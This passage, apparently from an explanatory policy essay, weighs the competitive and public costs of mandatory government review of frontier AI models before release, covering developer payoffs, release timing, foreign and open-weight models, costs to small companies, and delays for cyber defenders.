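| All three review | 90 each | 90 |
| A and B review, C doesn't | 45 each | 145 |
| Nobody reviews | 55 each | 55 |

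If a law covers all three developers, each earns 90. If it covers only A and B, they earn 45 each, less than if nobody had reviewed anything, so they would have good reason to lobby against it. The penalty would also have to be larger, because a developer that skips review can now gain on two rivals, which makes skipping worth 55 instead of 25.

The law could still be justified, because the table counts only the developers' earnings and leaves out the people whose data or computers an insecure model might expose. The law reduces the number of unreviewed models from three to one, which could be worth more to the public than A and B lose. But the public gains less if attackers can switch to C's model, as they could if C published its weights.

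### Thirty days between releases

How much a 30-day wait harms a developer depends on how often it and its rivals release new models. In 2026 the leading developers each released one about every two months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 on 9 June. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June and published its assessment of the stronger Astra on 1 September, 67 days later. A 30-day wait is therefore about half the time between one developer's major models. The 90 days in the May draft would have been longer than the whole interval, so a developer could have had its next model ready before the government finished reviewing the last one.

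The gap between rivals' releases is even shorter. OpenAI's preview came 17 days after Fable 5's launch. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been ready on the same day but only OpenAI had waited 30 days, Anthropic would have had a month to win OpenAI's customers. If both had waited 30 days, neither would have gained an advantage, although both would have started earning money from their new models a month later.

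Progress in hacking ability is another measure of how much a month's lead matters. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 16% in 30 days and 56% in 90. That is a noticeable lead after one month and a large one after three, at least for customers who need this ability.

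A month of review needn't delay a launch by a full month. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its preview, while it was presumably still preparing the model. A review that runs alongside the developer's own tests delays a launch much less than one that starts when they end, but it may be less reliable, because the developer can keep changing the model after the reviewer has tested it.

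### Rules for foreign developers and open weights

Supporters of mandatory review say a common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. OpenAI now makes a similar argument about limits on AI development. In late November 2026 it proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)). Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant frontier developers, and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

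A government can require a review before a foreign company sells a model in its market, though it can't make the company review everything it develops. In the invented game, C would then have to choose between a review and losing the customers in that market. Foreign companies respond to such rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices match the EU's Code of Practice and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). This is only modest evidence, because explaining existing practices costs much less than delaying a product.

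Chinese developers also face a wait at home, where a filing typically takes two to five months. But the filing doesn't delay weights they publish for users abroad.

Rules based on market access are hardest to apply to open-weight models, because someone in the United States can download a Chinese model without buying anything from its developer. The voluntary American framework excludes open models, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that some experts fear uneven competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the treatment of open models could help Chinese companies.

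The US government has other ways to limit the use of foreign open-weight models. In 2025 it considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered adding the developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would stop US companies from doing business with them without a licence. Such rules could influence a bank or a cloud company, which has assets to lose and can't easily hide what it runs, but they would do little to stop a criminal with a downloaded copy. Foreign open-weight models therefore weaken the case for using review to keep hacking tools from criminals more than they weaken the case for reviewing an assistant that a bank buys.

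### What review costs a small developer

Part of a review's cost is fixed. Someone has to prepare the documents, answer the reviewer's questions and build a secure way for outsiders to test the model. The hypothetical $3 million review in the office assistant example would equal 0.6% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $500 million, and 30% at one that brings in $10 million.

OpenAI's new system for monitoring training and testing has some costs that grow with the size of the company and others that don't. The computing power it needs rises with the amount of activity, so a small developer would pay less than a large one. But OpenAI also expects its safety, security and research teams to respond to the most urgent alerts, and to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A company of 20 people would struggle to keep specialists on call every night,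 even if it had little to monitor.

Secret rules, like those the White House showed mainly to large companies in August, give large developers a further advantage. According to Stan, the groups that asked for the rules to be published argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Publishing the procedure would remove that advantage at little cost, though smaller companies would still have to pay for the review itself.

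Limiting review to the few models above an ability threshold would help more, because it would exempt most small companies, few of which develop frontier models. In its policy, Anthropic suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary work and letting one safety analysis cover a whole category of models. A threshold wouldn't relieve competition at the frontier, because the few companies still covered would be the ones racing each other most closely. It would also exempt the small company whose medical-records assistant runs on an ordinary model.

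### Delay for defenders

A delay also keeps a better tool from people who would use it to repair software. In April 2026 OpenAI argued that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay with a few American developers for long. By October it was calling the present a "defender's window", a period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers everywhere have similar tools.

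If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a 30-day wait would use up a seventh to a quarter of that lead. A hospital that could have started looking for flaws in its network in September would have to wait until October, while attackers might still be able to download a similar model on the same date as before. OpenAI benefits from this argument because it sells these tools, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its motives. OpenAI also doesn't treat the argument as a reason to abandon review, since the same document supports testing by public institutions before deployment.

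The argument is much weaker if the model's safeguards don't work. Releasing it immediately would help attackers as well, and they need to find only one flaw that defenders haven't fixed. Spending a month improving the safeguards could help the hospital more than getting the model a month earlier. Which matters more varies by model, and a fixed waiting period can't be adjusted for that.

The June order allows staged access, which avoids part of this conflict, but defenders may still have to wait while the government examines the model. It might be better to let a few defenders start work, under close monitoring, while the government is still testing. The order also tells officials to help extend AI security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are unlikely to be among the first partners. Many of these institutions would also need money and staff to fix the flaws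 the model found.
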